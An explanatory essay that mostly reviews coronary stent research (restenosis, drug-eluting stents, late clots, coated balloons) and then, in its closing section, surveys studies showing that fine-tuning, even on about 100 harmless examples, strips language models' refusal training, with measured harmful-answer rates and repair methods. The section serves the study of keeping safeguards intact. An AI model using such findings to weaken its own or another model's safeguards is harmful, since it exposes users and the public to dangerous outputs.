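The balloon's late loss in this table comes from an assumed loss index of 0.47. With the late loss of 0.32 mm measured in BENESTENT, the artery would end at 1.78 mm, and the bare-metal stent's advantage over the balloon would be about half as large. The sirolimus stent's advantage would still be more than a millimetre.

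In the year after treatment, 27 of the 118 patients with standard stents had another procedure at the treated site, and none of the 120 with sirolimus stents did. The trial's design inflated the first number, because every patient was due for an X-ray at six months and in 11 of the 27 cases doctors treated a narrowing because the X-ray showed it. The other 16 patients had angina or an abnormal stress test. Even 16 against none is a large difference, but a doctor who waited for symptoms would have seen a smaller one. Cordis, the stent's manufacturer, paid for the trial and employed one of its authors.

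*Sirolimus-eluting stents versus standard stents in patients with stenosis* (2003) reports on SIRIUS, a trial of 1,058 people at 53 US centres who were harder to treat than the patients in RAVEL. Their narrowings averaged 14.4 mm long, compared with 9.6 mm in RAVEL, and 26% had diabetes, which raises the risk of restenosis. Within nine months, 16.6% of the patients with standard stents needed a repeat procedure at the treated site (target lesion revascularization), compared with 4.1% of those with sirolimus stents. Restenosis inside the stent was about 90% less common with sirolimus stents, but just upstream, where the artery had no stent, the rates did not clearly differ between the groups.

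SIRIUS therefore confirmed the benefit but did not repeat the perfect record. Target vessel failure, which also counts heart attacks, cardiac deaths and procedures elsewhere in the same artery, still occurred in 8.6% of the sirolimus group, compared with 21.0% of the standard group. Neither set of early results showed whether the drug had prevented the growth or postponed it, and Morice and colleagues left open whether the effect would last for several years.

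### When the stent itself narrows

Restenosis inside a stent differs from restenosis after balloon angioplasty alone because the stent already props the wall open, so most of what blocks the artery is new tissue. The simplest treatment is to inflate another balloon inside the stent, which squeezes the tissue and can open the mesh a little further. This nearly always looks successful at the time, but tissue can push back into the channel within minutes of the last inflation, and according to StatPearls the narrowing returns in up to half of patients.

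*Long-term angiographic follow-up after successful repeat balloon angioplasty for in-stent restenosis* (2001) followed the same patients through several rounds of treatment. Six months after 335 stenting procedures, 96 treated sites (29%) had restenosis. Doctors treated 72 of these sites with a balloon and reopened them all. Of the 55 stents re-examined about seven months later, 24 (44%) had narrowed again. Nineteen patients had a further balloon treatment. It succeeded in every case, but restenosis recurred in 12 of the 18 patients who were re-examined (67%).

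Each repair was less likely to hold than the one before. This could happen even if each balloon did no more damage than the last, because patients reached the third round only after the first two had failed. The later groups therefore contained a larger share of the arteries most prone to narrow again. Long stretches of new tissue were especially likely to come back. With only 18 patients in the last round, the rise from 44% to 67% could also be partly due to chance. Whatever the cause, a method that has failed twice is a poor choice for a patient's third attempt.

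Doctors tried removing the tissue. Balloons fitted with small blades cut into it, but they improved neither the narrowing nor patients' outcomes over seven months in the largest randomized comparison with ordinary balloons. Radiation from a source placed briefly inside the artery suppressed regrowth, but it required special equipment and protection for staff, and drug-eluting stents later worked better for treating restenosis inside bare-metal stents. A second stent holds back the tissue with a new dose of drug but leaves another layer of metal in the artery. *Paclitaxel-Coated Balloon for the Treatment of Multilayer In-Stent Restenosis* (Kirtane, Shlofmitz and colleagues, 2025) notes that restenosis inside several layers of stent recurs more often, and that doctors are reluctant to add another layer.

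### A drug without another frame

A drug-coated balloon avoids the extra layer. When inflated, it presses a drug, usually paclitaxel, into the tissue, and the doctor then removes the balloon. The old stent already prevents recoil and shrinkage, so the drug only has to limit tissue growth.

The first large US trial of this treatment was AGENT IDE. Doctors at 40 centres treated 600 patients between May 2021 and August 2022, 406 with a coated balloon and 194 with an uncoated one (*Paclitaxel-Coated Balloon vs Uncoated Balloon for Coronary In-Stent Restenosis*). The main outcome was target lesion failure, meaning a cardiac death, a heart attack caused by the treated artery, or a repeat procedure because the heart muscle was short of blood. After one year, the rate was 17.9% with the coated balloon and 28.7% with the uncoated one, according to the coated balloon's manufacturer, Boston Scientific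 (*AGENT IDE Trial*). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the coated balloon on 1 March 2024 (Healio, *Drug-coated balloon remains superior to uncoated balloon for coronary in-stent restenosis*, 2024).

After two years, the failure rates were 27% in the coated group and 34% in the uncoated group, according to the Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions (SCAI, 2025). The gap had shrunk from about 11 points to 7. Among patients who had no failure in the first year, about 11% of the coated group failed in the second, compared with 7% of the uncoated group. The coating may have only postponed some failures, but the same pattern could also appear if the most fragile cases in the uncoated group had already failed in the first year. The uncoated group also had only about ten second-year failures, too few to rule out chance.

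The advantage then stopped shrinking. Boston Scientific reports that target lesion failure was reduced by 27% after two years and 28% after three. Over three years, one patient in the coated group had a definite or probable clot in the stent, compared with seven in the much smaller uncoated group (0.3% and 3.8%). Patients in the coated group also needed fewer third and fourth procedures. By two years, their rate of repeat procedures after the first one was 69% lower, which suggests that the drug interrupted some of the cycle seen in the 2001 series. But the trial compared the coated balloon with a plain one, which was already known to do badly, so it does not show whether the coated balloon is better than another drug-eluting stent.

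### Coated balloons in untreated arteries

Using a coated balloon in an artery that has never had a stent is a harder test of the idea, because no frame holds the wall open. Some arteries widen after this treatment, but doctors cannot count on it.

Recent trials reduce the problem by allowing a stent when the balloon is not enough. SELUTION DeNovo, summarized in SCAI's *Coverage of CRT 2026* (2026), enrolled 3,323 patients at 62 sites. Its balloon leaves tiny reservoirs that release sirolimus over 90 days, somewhat longer than the early sirolimus stents did. In the balloon group, 20% of patients needed a stent, so the trial compares stenting everyone with stenting only those who seem to need it.

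EconoTimes' *TRANSFORM II* (2026) reports on a similar trial presented on 1 November 2026. Doctors in 11 countries treated 1,842 patients with either a sirolimus-coated balloon or an everolimus-eluting stent. After a year, target lesion failure had occurred in 2.1% of the balloon group and 2.4% of the stent group, and 7.6% of the balloon group had also received a stent. The balloon met the trial's criterion for being no worse than a stent, but that criterion allowed a failure rate up to 1.5 percentage points higher, which is more than half the stent group's rate.

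Two other details call for caution. The researchers assigned the treatment only after a doctor had successfully opened the artery with ordinary tools, so the comparison excluded arteries that responded badly to that first step. Doctors also treated the same site again, for any reason, in 2.5% of the balloon group and 1.1% of the stent group, but the rates were almost equal (0.9% and 0.8%) for repeat treatments prompted by a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The extra procedures may have been unnecessary, or they may reflect early narrowing that has not yet caused trouble. The trial's chair, Bernardo Cortese, pointed out that follow-up had lasted only one year, and the researchers plan to continue it for up to five.

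### Current practice

A drug-eluting stent is still the usual treatment for a newly opened coronary artery, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Fewer stents, positive outcomes* (2026). Iglesias (2026) asks in *Drug-coated balloons for de novo coronary lesions* whether cardiologists are ready to leave no implant in such arteries.

Coated balloons are better established for treating restenosis inside a stent, which accounts for about one in ten catheter treatments. European guidelines gave them the strongest class of recommendation for this use in 2014, a decade before the first US approval (The Hospitalist, 2023). *Use of Paclitaxel-Coated Balloons in the United States* (Lalani, Secemsky and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent as still the only coated coronary balloon approved for this use. The main alternative is another drug-eluting stent.

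The choice depends on why the stent narrowed. According to StatPearls, the best-known preventable cause is a stent that never opened fully, which a drug cannot correct. Doctors therefore look inside the stent with ultrasound or a light-based scan before deciding, and widen the metal first if it is too tight. Studies have found it safe to leave a narrowed stent alone, even when the X-ray shows restenosis, if the blood pressure beyond the narrowing is more than 75% of the pressure before it, measured when flow is greatest.

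## What happens to treated arteries after the first year

Researchers followed the patients in RAVEL and SIRIUS for five years to see whether sirolimus had only postponed the growth of new tissue. If it had, patients with sirolimus stents would have lost their advantage in the years after the drug ran out. The table gives the share of patients who had another procedure at the treated site.

| | Sirolimus stent | Bare-metal stent | Difference |
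|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, 1 year | 0.8% | 24.1% | 23.3 points |
| RAVEL, 3 years | 6.2% | 25.0% | 18.8 points |
| RAVEL, 5 years | 10.3% | 26.0% | 15.7 points |
| SIRIUS, 9 months | 4.1% | 16.6% | 12.5 points |
| SIRIUS, 5 years | 9.4% | 24.2% | 14.8 points |

In RAVEL, the sirolimus stent seems to have postponed some repeat procedures. The sirolimus group had almost none in the first year and then a small, steady number, while the bare-metal group's total hardly changed after the first year. By the fifth year, the difference between the groups had shrunk by a third. SIRIUS looks different, because both groups had similar numbers of new events between the first and fifth years, according to *Five-year follow-up after sirolimus-eluting stent implantation results of the SIRIUS* (2009). NEJM Journal Watch puts the rise in repeat procedures over that period at about 4% in each group.

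SIRIUS deserves more weight than RAVEL because it had more than four times as many patients. The late rise in RAVEL's sirolimus group amounts to about 11 people. RAVEL's routine X-rays also prompted early treatments, which may have left fewer bare-metal stents to treat later.

Larger pools of data support the SIRIUS results. *Safety and Efficacy of Sirolimus- and Paclitaxel-Eluting Coronary Stents* (Stone, Moses and colleagues, 2007) combined nine double-blind trials with 5,261 patients. The difference in repeat procedures between drug-eluting and bare-metal stents peaked at about one year and stayed at that level through the fourth. In the four sirolimus trials, 15.2% of the sirolimus patients and 30.1% of the bare-metal patients needed another procedure somewhere in the treated artery within five years (*5-year clinical outcomes after sirolimus-eluting stent implantation*, 2009).

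The drug therefore permanently prevented most of the early narrowing, but it did not protect against later problems. When both groups gain the same number of new cases, the difference in percentage points stays the same while the relative advantage shrinks. In SIRIUS, the sirolimus group had 75% fewer repeat procedures at nine months and 61% fewer at five years. The benefit seems to shrink if judged by that ratio alone, but the number of procedures avoided per hundred patients had not fallen.

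### Why clots form late

Drug-eluting stents also carry a risk of stent thrombosis, a blood clot that forms in the stent. Cardiologists call it "very late" when it happens more than a year after the procedure. Unlike restenosis, which develops over months, a clot can close the artery within minutes and cause a heart attack.

Drug-eluting stents prevent restenosis by releasing a drug that stops cells from multiplying, but the drug also delays the growth of new tissue and endothelium, the artery's lining, over the stent. Platelets stick to the exposed metal until it is covered, so the risk of clotting lasts longer. *Pathology of drug-eluting stents in humans* (2006) examined stented arteries from autopsies. Endothelium covered about 56% of the surface of drug-eluting stents, compared with 90% for bare-metal stents of similar age. Fibrin, the protein mesh that holds a clot together, also persisted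 in the drug-eluting stents.

The pathologists found delayed healing behind every late clot in these stents. Healing was even harder where stents overlapped, were very long, were placed at a fork in the artery or did not touch the wall. Failed stents are overrepresented in autopsies, but doctors who used a small camera to look inside living patients' arteries also found uncovered struts two years after treatment. The polymer that carries the drug may also contribute to the clots, because it stays in the artery after the drug has gone and some patients react to it.

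### The alarm of 2006

Individual cardiologists had warned about late clots since 2003. In *Have we been misled by the ESC DES firestorm?*, Cook and Meier describe how those warnings became a public alarm over six months in 2006. They defend the stents, and their account is openly partisan.

BASKET-LATE, a Basel study presented at a cardiology congress in Atlanta in March, followed 746 patients who had gone six months without a major event. They then stopped taking clopidogrel, a drug that keeps platelets from clumping. Over the next year, 4.9% of those with drug-eluting stents died of heart disease or had a heart attack, compared with 1.3% of those with bare-metal stents. Two-thirds of the patients had drug-eluting stents, so these rates correspond to about 24 people and three people respectively. Late clots, together with the deaths and heart attacks linked to them, were twice as common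 with drug-eluting stents (2.6% versus 1.3%). Over the full 18 months, however, the combined rate of cardiac deaths and heart attacks did not differ between the groups.

The autopsy findings followed in Paris in May. On 3 September, at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in Barcelona, two researchers presented separate analyses of the randomized trials. Edoardo Camenzind of Geneva found that death or a serious heart attack was 38% more common with sirolimus stents than with bare-metal stents, according to HCPLive's *October 2006 Newsbeat* (2006). With paclitaxel stents the increase was 16%, which could easily have been chance. Alain Nordmann also found more deaths with sirolimus stents, but the extra deaths were from causes other than heart disease, so clots in a coronary artery would not explain them.

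Newspapers and some cardiologists took the findings to mean that the stents killed people. Worldwide sales, which had peaked that year at almost $6 billion, then fell sharply, as Medical Device Daily reports. The FDA called a public meeting of outside experts for 7 and 8 December. According to Cardiac Interventions Today's *FDA Panel Addresses Late Stent Thrombosis in DESs* (2007), the panel accepted that clots were slightly more common from one year onwards when the stents were used as approved, but it found no increase in deaths or heart attacks. The panel suggested that the studies might have been too small to detect the harm, or that the stents might have prevented enough problems from restenosis to offset it.

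### What larger studies found

The randomized trials confirmed the late clots and showed how often they occurred. After the first year, Stone and colleagues counted five clots with sirolimus stents and none with the bare-metal stents in the same trials. They counted nine with paclitaxel stents and two with the bare-metal stents in those trials. The excess was about one clot for every 500 patients followed for a year. An earlier analysis of 14 pooled trials, *Late thrombosis of drug-eluting stents* (2006), found five very late clots per 1,000 patients with drug-eluting stents. In Stone's analysis, deaths and heart attacks over four years did not clearly differ between the groups.

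Part of the dispute was about which clots to count. *Stent thrombosis in randomized clinical trials of drug-eluting stents* (2007) applied a single, broader definition to trials that had each used a narrower one. In the sirolimus trials, this raised the four-year rate from 0.6% to 1.7% with bare-metal stents but only from 1.2% to 1.5% with sirolimus stents, so the sirolimus stent's overall disadvantage disappeared. But between years one and four, definite or probable clots still occurred in 0.9% of the sirolimus group and 0.4% of the bare-metal group. The four-year totals hid this late difference because the bare-metal group had more clots in the first year. There were so few clots that either difference could be due to chance.

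Sweden's national registry of coronary procedures covers far more patients than the trials, but without random assignment. Its first analysis, which covered patients treated in 2003 and 2004, added to the alarm in early 2007. After the first six months, the risk of death was 32% higher with drug-eluting stents, an absolute increase of 0.5% (*The SCAAR-scare in perspective*). By September, the researchers had added more patients and a fourth year of follow-up, and they no longer found a higher risk of death with drug-eluting stents, though they still found more clots (European Society of Cardiology, *Long term follow up of additional Swedish registry data*, 2007). NEJM Journal Watch reports that a 2009 update again found no difference in deaths or heart attacks.

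In *Stent thrombosis rates the first year and beyond*, Varenhorst, Lindholm and colleagues (2018) link the change to shifts in which patients doctors chose for drug-eluting stents and which anti-clotting drugs they gave them. Their own analysis covers 207,291 stents implanted in Sweden between 2007 and January 2014, in which 2,268 clots formed by the end of 2014. The table gives the risk of a clot relative to a bare-metal stent, adjusted for differences between patients.

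| | First year | After the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Older drug-eluting stents | 0.56 | 1.82 |
| Newer drug-eluting stents | 0.48 | 1.21 |

Compared with bare-metal stents, the older drug-eluting stents roughly halved the risk of a clot in the first year but nearly doubled it afterwards. With the newer drug-eluting stents, the difference in late risk was small enough that it could be due to chance. Statistical adjustment may not have made the groups fully comparable, since a third of the bare-metal stents went into patients with the most severe type of heart attack, compared with 19% of the newer drug-eluting stents and 11% of the older ones. The registry also did not record how long patients took anti-clotting drugs.

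*Long-Term Safety of Drug-Eluting and Bare-Metal Stents* (Palmerini, Benedetto and colleagues, 2015) combined 51 randomized trials with 52,158 patients and at least three years of follow-up. Patients given cobalt-chromium stents that release everolimus had fewer clots, heart attacks and deaths than those given bare-metal stents or either first-generation drug-eluting stent. Some of these differences took years to appear. In PROTECT, a trial of nearly 8,800 patients, clotting was no less common with a zotarolimus stent than with the sirolimus stent at three years, the planned endpoint, but it was less common at four years.

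### Two drugs as upkeep

Doctors could not remove the older stents, so they tried to prevent clots with aspirin and clopidogrel tablets, which block platelets in different ways. The instructions for the first two drug-eluting stents called for at least three months of clopidogrel with the sirolimus stent and six with the paclitaxel stent. The FDA's panel wanted the instructions to refer to professional guidelines that recommended 12 months of clopidogrel for patients at low risk of bleeding, and aspirin indefinitely.

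The condition about bleeding matters because these drugs weaken clotting throughout the body. Each additional month of treatment protects the stent but also exposes the patient to the risk of bleeding in the stomach or brain. A patient who needs an operation may also have to stop taking the tablets at a dangerous time.

The evidence at the time suggested that a longer course of clopidogrel might help. One study followed 4,666 patients with stents, about a third of them drug-eluting. NEJM Journal Watch reports that among patients with drug-eluting stents who had no major event in the first six months, 2.0% of those still taking clopidogrel had died by 24 months, compared with 5.3% of those who had stopped. Patients with bare-metal stents showed no such difference. People who keep taking their tablets often look after themselves better in other ways, and this could explain some of the gap,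 but it would be odd for that to matter with only one kind of stent.

Stone and colleagues obtained the medication records of the 14 patients with very late clots in drug-eluting stents. Two were taking both aspirin and clopidogrel, five were taking only aspirin, six were taking neither, and the status of one was unknown. This is weaker evidence than it seems that stopping the drugs led to clots, because the trials required only two to six months of clopidogrel. Many patients without clots had presumably stopped as well, and the researchers had no consistent record of who had. The two clots in patients taking both drugs show that the combination does not always prevent them.

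Better stents reduced the need for continued medication. In a pooled analysis of four trials that compared everolimus and paclitaxel stents, stopping both anti-clotting drugs after six months was linked to more clots in patients with paclitaxel stents but not in those with everolimus stents.

### Patients the trials had left out

RAVEL, SIRIUS and the main paclitaxel trials enrolled patients with a single, previously untreated narrowing of limited length. Doctors soon used the stents far more widely. By late 2006, at least 60% of drug-eluting stent use was off-label, meaning outside the device's approved purpose, according to the FDA. Managed Healthcare Executive (2007) gives a possible figure of 75%. Off-label use is legal because the FDA regulates how companies make and promote a device but not how doctors use it.

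The trials that led to the stents' approval therefore represented a minority of patients. The panel agreed that clots, heart attacks and deaths were more common in off-label use than in approved use. Some of that increase was to be expected, because patients with more complicated disease do worse whatever the treatment. But the pathologists had found that arteries heal slowly where stents are long, overlap or sit at a fork, and doctors treating complex disease often have to use stents in those ways. Off-label use is a close medical counterpart of distribution shift, because the same stent was used in new conditions that affected its known weakness, slow healing.

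Off-label patients had a higher risk than patients in approved use, but only a comparison of the two stents in similar patients can show whether they would have done better with bare metal. Cook and Meier list several registries of everyday practice in which mortality was equal or lower with drug-eluting stents. In Massachusetts, for example, it was 2.5 percentage points lower after two years among patients matched on recorded characteristics. Doctors may still have given bare-metal stents to people whose frailty the records did not capture. The panel asked for more studies and, in the meantime, for a label warning that results in off-label use might differ from those in the trials.

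### New disease inside the stent

Besides clots, a late problem in stented arteries is neoatherosclerosis, in which fatty plaque forms in the new tissue that grew over the stent's struts. The plaque can narrow the artery again, or break open and cause a clot. *The pathology of neoatherosclerosis in human coronary implants* (2011) examined stents from 299 autopsies. Earlier reports had described the condition in bare-metal stents only rarely, and usually more than five years after the procedure. Varenhorst and colleagues cite the 2011 study as evidence that neoatherosclerosis is more common in drug-eluting stents than in bare-metal ones, and begins sooner. Incomplete healing may be the reason, since a poorly formed lining probably lets more fat pass from the blood into the artery wall.

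Late catch-up is a different process, in which tissue growth that the drug held back resumes once the drug is gone. RAVEL's sirolimus results are consistent with late catch-up. But counting repeat procedures cannot distinguish it from neoatherosclerosis, since both narrow the stent. The steady difference in Stone's nine trials suggests that catch-up was not common enough to undo much of the early benefit.

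### About 2% a year

Madhavan, Kirtane and colleagues (2020) give the fullest account of the later years in *Stent-Related Adverse Events >1 Year After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention*. They combined the individual records of 25,032 patients from 19 randomized trials, including RAVEL and SIRIUS, and counted patients who died of heart disease, had a heart attack or needed a repeat procedure at the treated site because the heart muscle wasn't getting enough blood.

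The later rates cover only patients who had no event in the first year, so the rates for the two periods can't simply be added. Of 100 patients with bare-metal stents, 17.9 had an event in the first year. Of the remaining 82.1, 9.7% had one in the next four years. That adds 8.0 patients, for a total of 25.9, and the first year accounts for 69% of them. The table gives the same calculation for each type of stent.

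| | First year | Years 1 to 5, if no earlier event | Five-year total | Share in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare-metal | 17.9% | 9.7% | 25.9% | 69% |
| First-generation drug-eluting | 8.2% | 11.0% | 18.3% | 45% |
| Second-generation drug-eluting | 5.1% | 8.3% | 13.0% | 39% |

A one-year trial would have recorded most of the failures with bare-metal stents but would miss most of those with second-generation stents. This is largely because the newer stents cut first-year events by more than two-thirds and left later events almost unchanged. Over five years, patients with second-generation stents still had half as many events as those with bare-metal stents.

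After the first year, events continued at about 2% a year with every type of stent and showed no sign of slowing by year five. The comparison between types is slightly biased against the newer stents, because more of the fragile arteries in the bare-metal group had already failed in the first year.

The 2% also includes events that may be unrelated to the stent, such as a heart attack caused by another artery. Repeat procedures at the treated site are a more specific measure. With second-generation stents, they occurred in 4.4% of patients between years one and five, or about 1.1% a year. Among Grüntzig's Zurich patients, who were treated with a balloon alone, late restenosis occurred at a rate of roughly 1% a year. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that four decades of engineering improved first-year results much more than later ones.

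Madhavan and colleagues warn that events at the treated site might eventually affect more than half of all patients, since many people live with a stent for 20 years or longer. That seems too high for 20 years. If 5% of patients were affected in the first year and 2% of the rest in each later year, about 35% would be affected after 20 years, and it would take more than 30 years to reach half. Their estimate also depends on a rate measured for five years staying constant for decades.

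Recent results don't show that the late risk has gone. A 2025 review, *Drug-Eluting Stent Use in Percutaneous Coronary Interventions*, includes the five-year results of TARGET All Comers, which compared two modern stents in 1,653 patients. One stent releases sirolimus from a polymer that breaks down, and the other releases everolimus from a permanent polymer. Between 15% and 18% of patients in each group had a failure at the treated site, with no clear difference between the stents.

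### The treated artery and the others

Atherosclerosis affects all the coronary arteries, so a patient can return with chest pain while the stent is still working. In *Target and non-target vessel related events at 10 years*, Coughlan, Aytekin and colleagues (2022) followed 4,953 patients with newer drug-eluting stents in two German trials. They counted heart attacks and repeat procedures separately for arteries that had received a stent and those that had not.

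| | Treated arteries | Other arteries |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| Years 1 to 10 | 11.2% | 22.4% |
| All ten years | 25.8% | 30.3% |

The first event in the treated arteries came early, at a median of 205 days, compared with 684 days in the other arteries. But the trial protocols recommended an X-ray at six to eight months, a window that includes day 205. As in RAVEL, routine X-rays probably raised the first-year figures above those of ordinary practice.

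From the second year onwards, events were twice as common in untreated arteries as in treated ones, but there were also more untreated arteries. If a typical patient had one treated main artery and two untreated ones, the rate per artery would be about the same, which suggests that much of the late trouble in treated arteries is ordinary disease. This estimate is rough because some patients had several arteries treated. The researchers also assigned events to whole arteries, so a new narrowing several centimetres from the stent was counted as an event in the treated artery.

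Heart attacks do not fit this pattern. Over ten years, 4.4% of patients had one caused by a treated artery and 1.7% had one caused by another artery, so a problem in a treated artery was more likely to be dangerous. Stents with a permanent polymer coating, a polymer coating that breaks down, or no polymer had similar ten-year results, which is evidence against the permanent polymer being the main cause of late events in newer stents.

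### The stent that dissolved

A treated artery needs support mainly in the first months. After that, a permanent metal stent can break, irritate the artery wall or give clots a surface to form on. Engineers therefore designed dissolving scaffolds to improve long-term results, as Madhavan and colleagues note.

The best-known dissolving stent was Abbott's Absorb, a mesh of polylactide, a plastic that the body breaks down over about three years. It released everolimus, as the company's metal stents did. Polylactide is weaker than metal, so the struts had to be about 150 micrometres thick, like those of the first drug-eluting stents. US regulators approved Absorb in 2016 after the ABSORB III trial, in which its one-year results met the criterion for being no worse than a metal everolimus stent.

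Over longer follow-up, clots were more common in the scaffold than in the metal stent, including after the first year. The extra clots formed while the scaffold was still dissolving, before patients could benefit from its absence. Thick struts disturb the flow of blood and take longer to cover, and a scaffold that breaks up unevenly can leave loose pieces in the channel. Abbott stopped selling Absorb in 2017.

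## Safety training after further training and model updates

Many models are trained further after they have learned to refuse dangerous requests. A company may fine-tune a model on its own records, and the developer may train it in new skills for the next version. Either could undo the safety training, much as an artery's recoil undoes part of the stretching done by the balloon. Researchers have tested this mostly on small models with published weights, because they can retrain those freely and run the same safety test before and after.

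The worry that further training weakens safeguards dates from 2023, when Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* As expected, harmful training examples could make a model more harmful. More surprisingly, harmless, general-purpose examples also removed part of the safety training, so a customer who only wanted a better maths tutor could weaken the model's refusals without knowing it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recounts this finding and later work.

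### The pull of the pretraining data

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation they call elasticity. They argue that a model tends to return towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining whenever further training disturbs it.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a way of compressing text. A computer can store a predictable word in fewer bits than a surprising one. A word that the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict text therefore amounts to training it to compress that text. The model has a limited number of weights, so it can't fit everything perfectly. Because the pretraining text is far larger than the set of safety examples, fitting it slightly better saves more bits in total than fitting the safety examples much better. Ji and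 colleagues compare this to a region that invests in its metropolis before its villages.

They then consider a model that fits a large dataset, a small one and an even smaller third one, which represents later fine-tuning. They prove that as the third dataset grows, the model compresses the other two less well, and that the fit to the small dataset worsens faster, by roughly the ratio of the large dataset's size to the small one's. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen about 10,000 times as fast. Similarly, when two springs are joined end to end, the same pull stretches the weaker one further, with dataset size corresponding to stiffness.

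The theorem describes a model that fits all three datasets at once. Fine-tuning normally uses only the new data, so the pretraining text can affect the result only through the weights learned from it. The proof also assumes that the data follow a particular skewed distribution, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge this assumption as its main limitation. The theorem gives a reason to expect elasticity, but the evidence for elasticity in real models comes from experiments.

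To test for what they call resistance, the researchers saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning. They trained earlier copies to imitate the answers of later ones, and later copies to imitate the answers of earlier ones. Imitating earlier copies produced a smaller prediction error than imitating later ones in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. The difference was sometimes clear (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). Elasticity could explain it, but so could the later copies' additional training on this kind of material, which may have made them better at imitating any such answers.

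The rebound experiments bear more directly on whether safety lasts. The researchers trained copies of Llama 2 and Gemma on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on smaller numbers of unsafe ones. Safety fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Copies trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

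The extra safety training increased the later loss by more than it increased the initial gain, which is the reverse of the cardiologists' rule of "the bigger the better". However, the researchers chose the second dataset to oppose the first, so the result does not explain why harmless data weakens refusals.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested elasticity by fine-tuning two models on 3,000 harmless examples and comparing the results with the pretrained and safety-trained versions. As elasticity predicts, the examples that called for the largest weight changes brought the models closest to their pretrained behaviour. They also did the most harm to safety. The researchers scored how much random disturbance of the weights a model's safety can withstand. The models kept 62 to 72% of that score after training on the most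 disruptive examples, 73 to 78% after a random selection, and 83 to 88% after a selection from the middle of the range.

Choosing data carefully therefore prevents part of the loss. But these percentages are shares of the whole original score, not just the part that safety training added. If the pretrained models would have scored above zero, the share of the safety training gain that survived is smaller than these percentages.

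### Why safety can fail suddenly

Elasticity is one of several explanations for why further training weakens safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists it beside findings that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and depends on a small share of the weights. If so few weights matter, it is puzzling that training on maths problems disturbs them at all.

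*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the puzzle geometrically. A model is a point in a space with one dimension for each weight, and training moves the point. In a model with a billion weights, a random movement would have on average only a ten-millionth of its squared length in any fixed set of 100 directions. If safety depended on those directions, unrelated training should almost never harm it.

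Springer and colleagues explain that training follows a curve, because each step goes in the direction that most reduces the error on the new task, and that direction changes as the model changes. They prove that if safety depends on a few sensitive directions and the path bends towards them, the model will drift into them even when its first steps avoid them. The distance it drifts grows at least with the square of the training time, and the damage grows with the square of that distance, so the damage grows at least with the fourth power of the training time. At that rate, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. A model could therefore look unharmed after a short run and fail soon afterwards if training continues.

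The proof applies only early in training and only to models that meet its conditions. The researchers confirmed experimentally that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but they did not trace the fourth-power curve itself. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, and had another model rate their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The average rating rose from 1.24 to 3.42 for Qwen and from 1.11 to 1.38 for Llama after the researchers trained all the weights on 100 maths problems.

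They repeated the test with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. After this training on the maths problems, Llama's average was 1.10, no worse than before, while Qwen's was 3.63. Springer and colleagues call the decline inevitable when their conditions hold, but the Llama result suggests that some harmless fine-tuning does not meet those conditions.

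### A hundred ordinary examples

In September 2026, Guo, Chen and colleagues reported a much larger loss in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They tested three versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B: the released model, one with extra safety training on 256 examples, and one with extra safety training on about 10,000. They then fine-tuned all six on ordinary instructions with harmless answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered afterwards.

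| | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6 | 75 | 71 | 2 | 45 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 | 86 | 75 | 25 | 59 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 60 | 68 | 11 | 31 |
| Qwen, as released | 7 | 64 | 58 | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72 | 69 | 0 | 21 |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 68 | 58 | 3 | 17 |

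When the researchers trained all the weights, 100 examples did about as much harm as 5,000. This early collapse and later plateau resemble restenosis, in which most of the narrowing occurs within three months. With LoRA, most versions showed little harm after 100 examples but much more after 5,000. A developer could not assume from a good result after a short LoRA run that a longer run would also be safe.

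Extra safety training gave little protection. After all their weights were trained on 100 examples, both models did worse with 256 additional safety examples than without them, which is consistent with the rebound Ji describes. But Llama did better with 10,000 additional safety examples than with 256, which we would not expect from rebound.

The training damaged general knowledge as well as safety. The released Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69% to 55% after training on the 100 examples, while Qwen's fell from 74% to 70%. Most customers would not accept training that lowers a model's score on a general test by a fifth, so the figures for Llama probably overstate what happens in careful commercial use.

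Guo and colleagues then investigated what had failed by translating the intermediate results of each of the models' processing layers into words. In a fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal still grew through the later layers, but a signal for compliance grew earlier and became stronger. Copying the final layer's state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of refusal's original lead over compliance. The fine-tuned model still represented the request as harmful, but this no longer determined the answer.

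Repair took similarly little work. Ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero after a 100-example training run, and 50 were enough after a 5,000-example run. Making the model begin its reply with an apology cut the rate from 86% to 35% in one version of Llama and from 60% to 2% in another. Repeated balloon treatment inside a stent, by contrast, often failed again within months. Restored refusals may be no more durable than the original ones, though, since a few examples probably give little protection against another round of training.

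Repairing a model's safety training also requires someone to notice the loss. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent the loss during fine-tuning. They treat it as a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one, and they borrowed remedies from research on that problem. Some penalize changes to the weights that matter most for safety. Others reuse stored safety examples during later training, and one merges the weights of the safety-trained and fine-tuned models afterwards.

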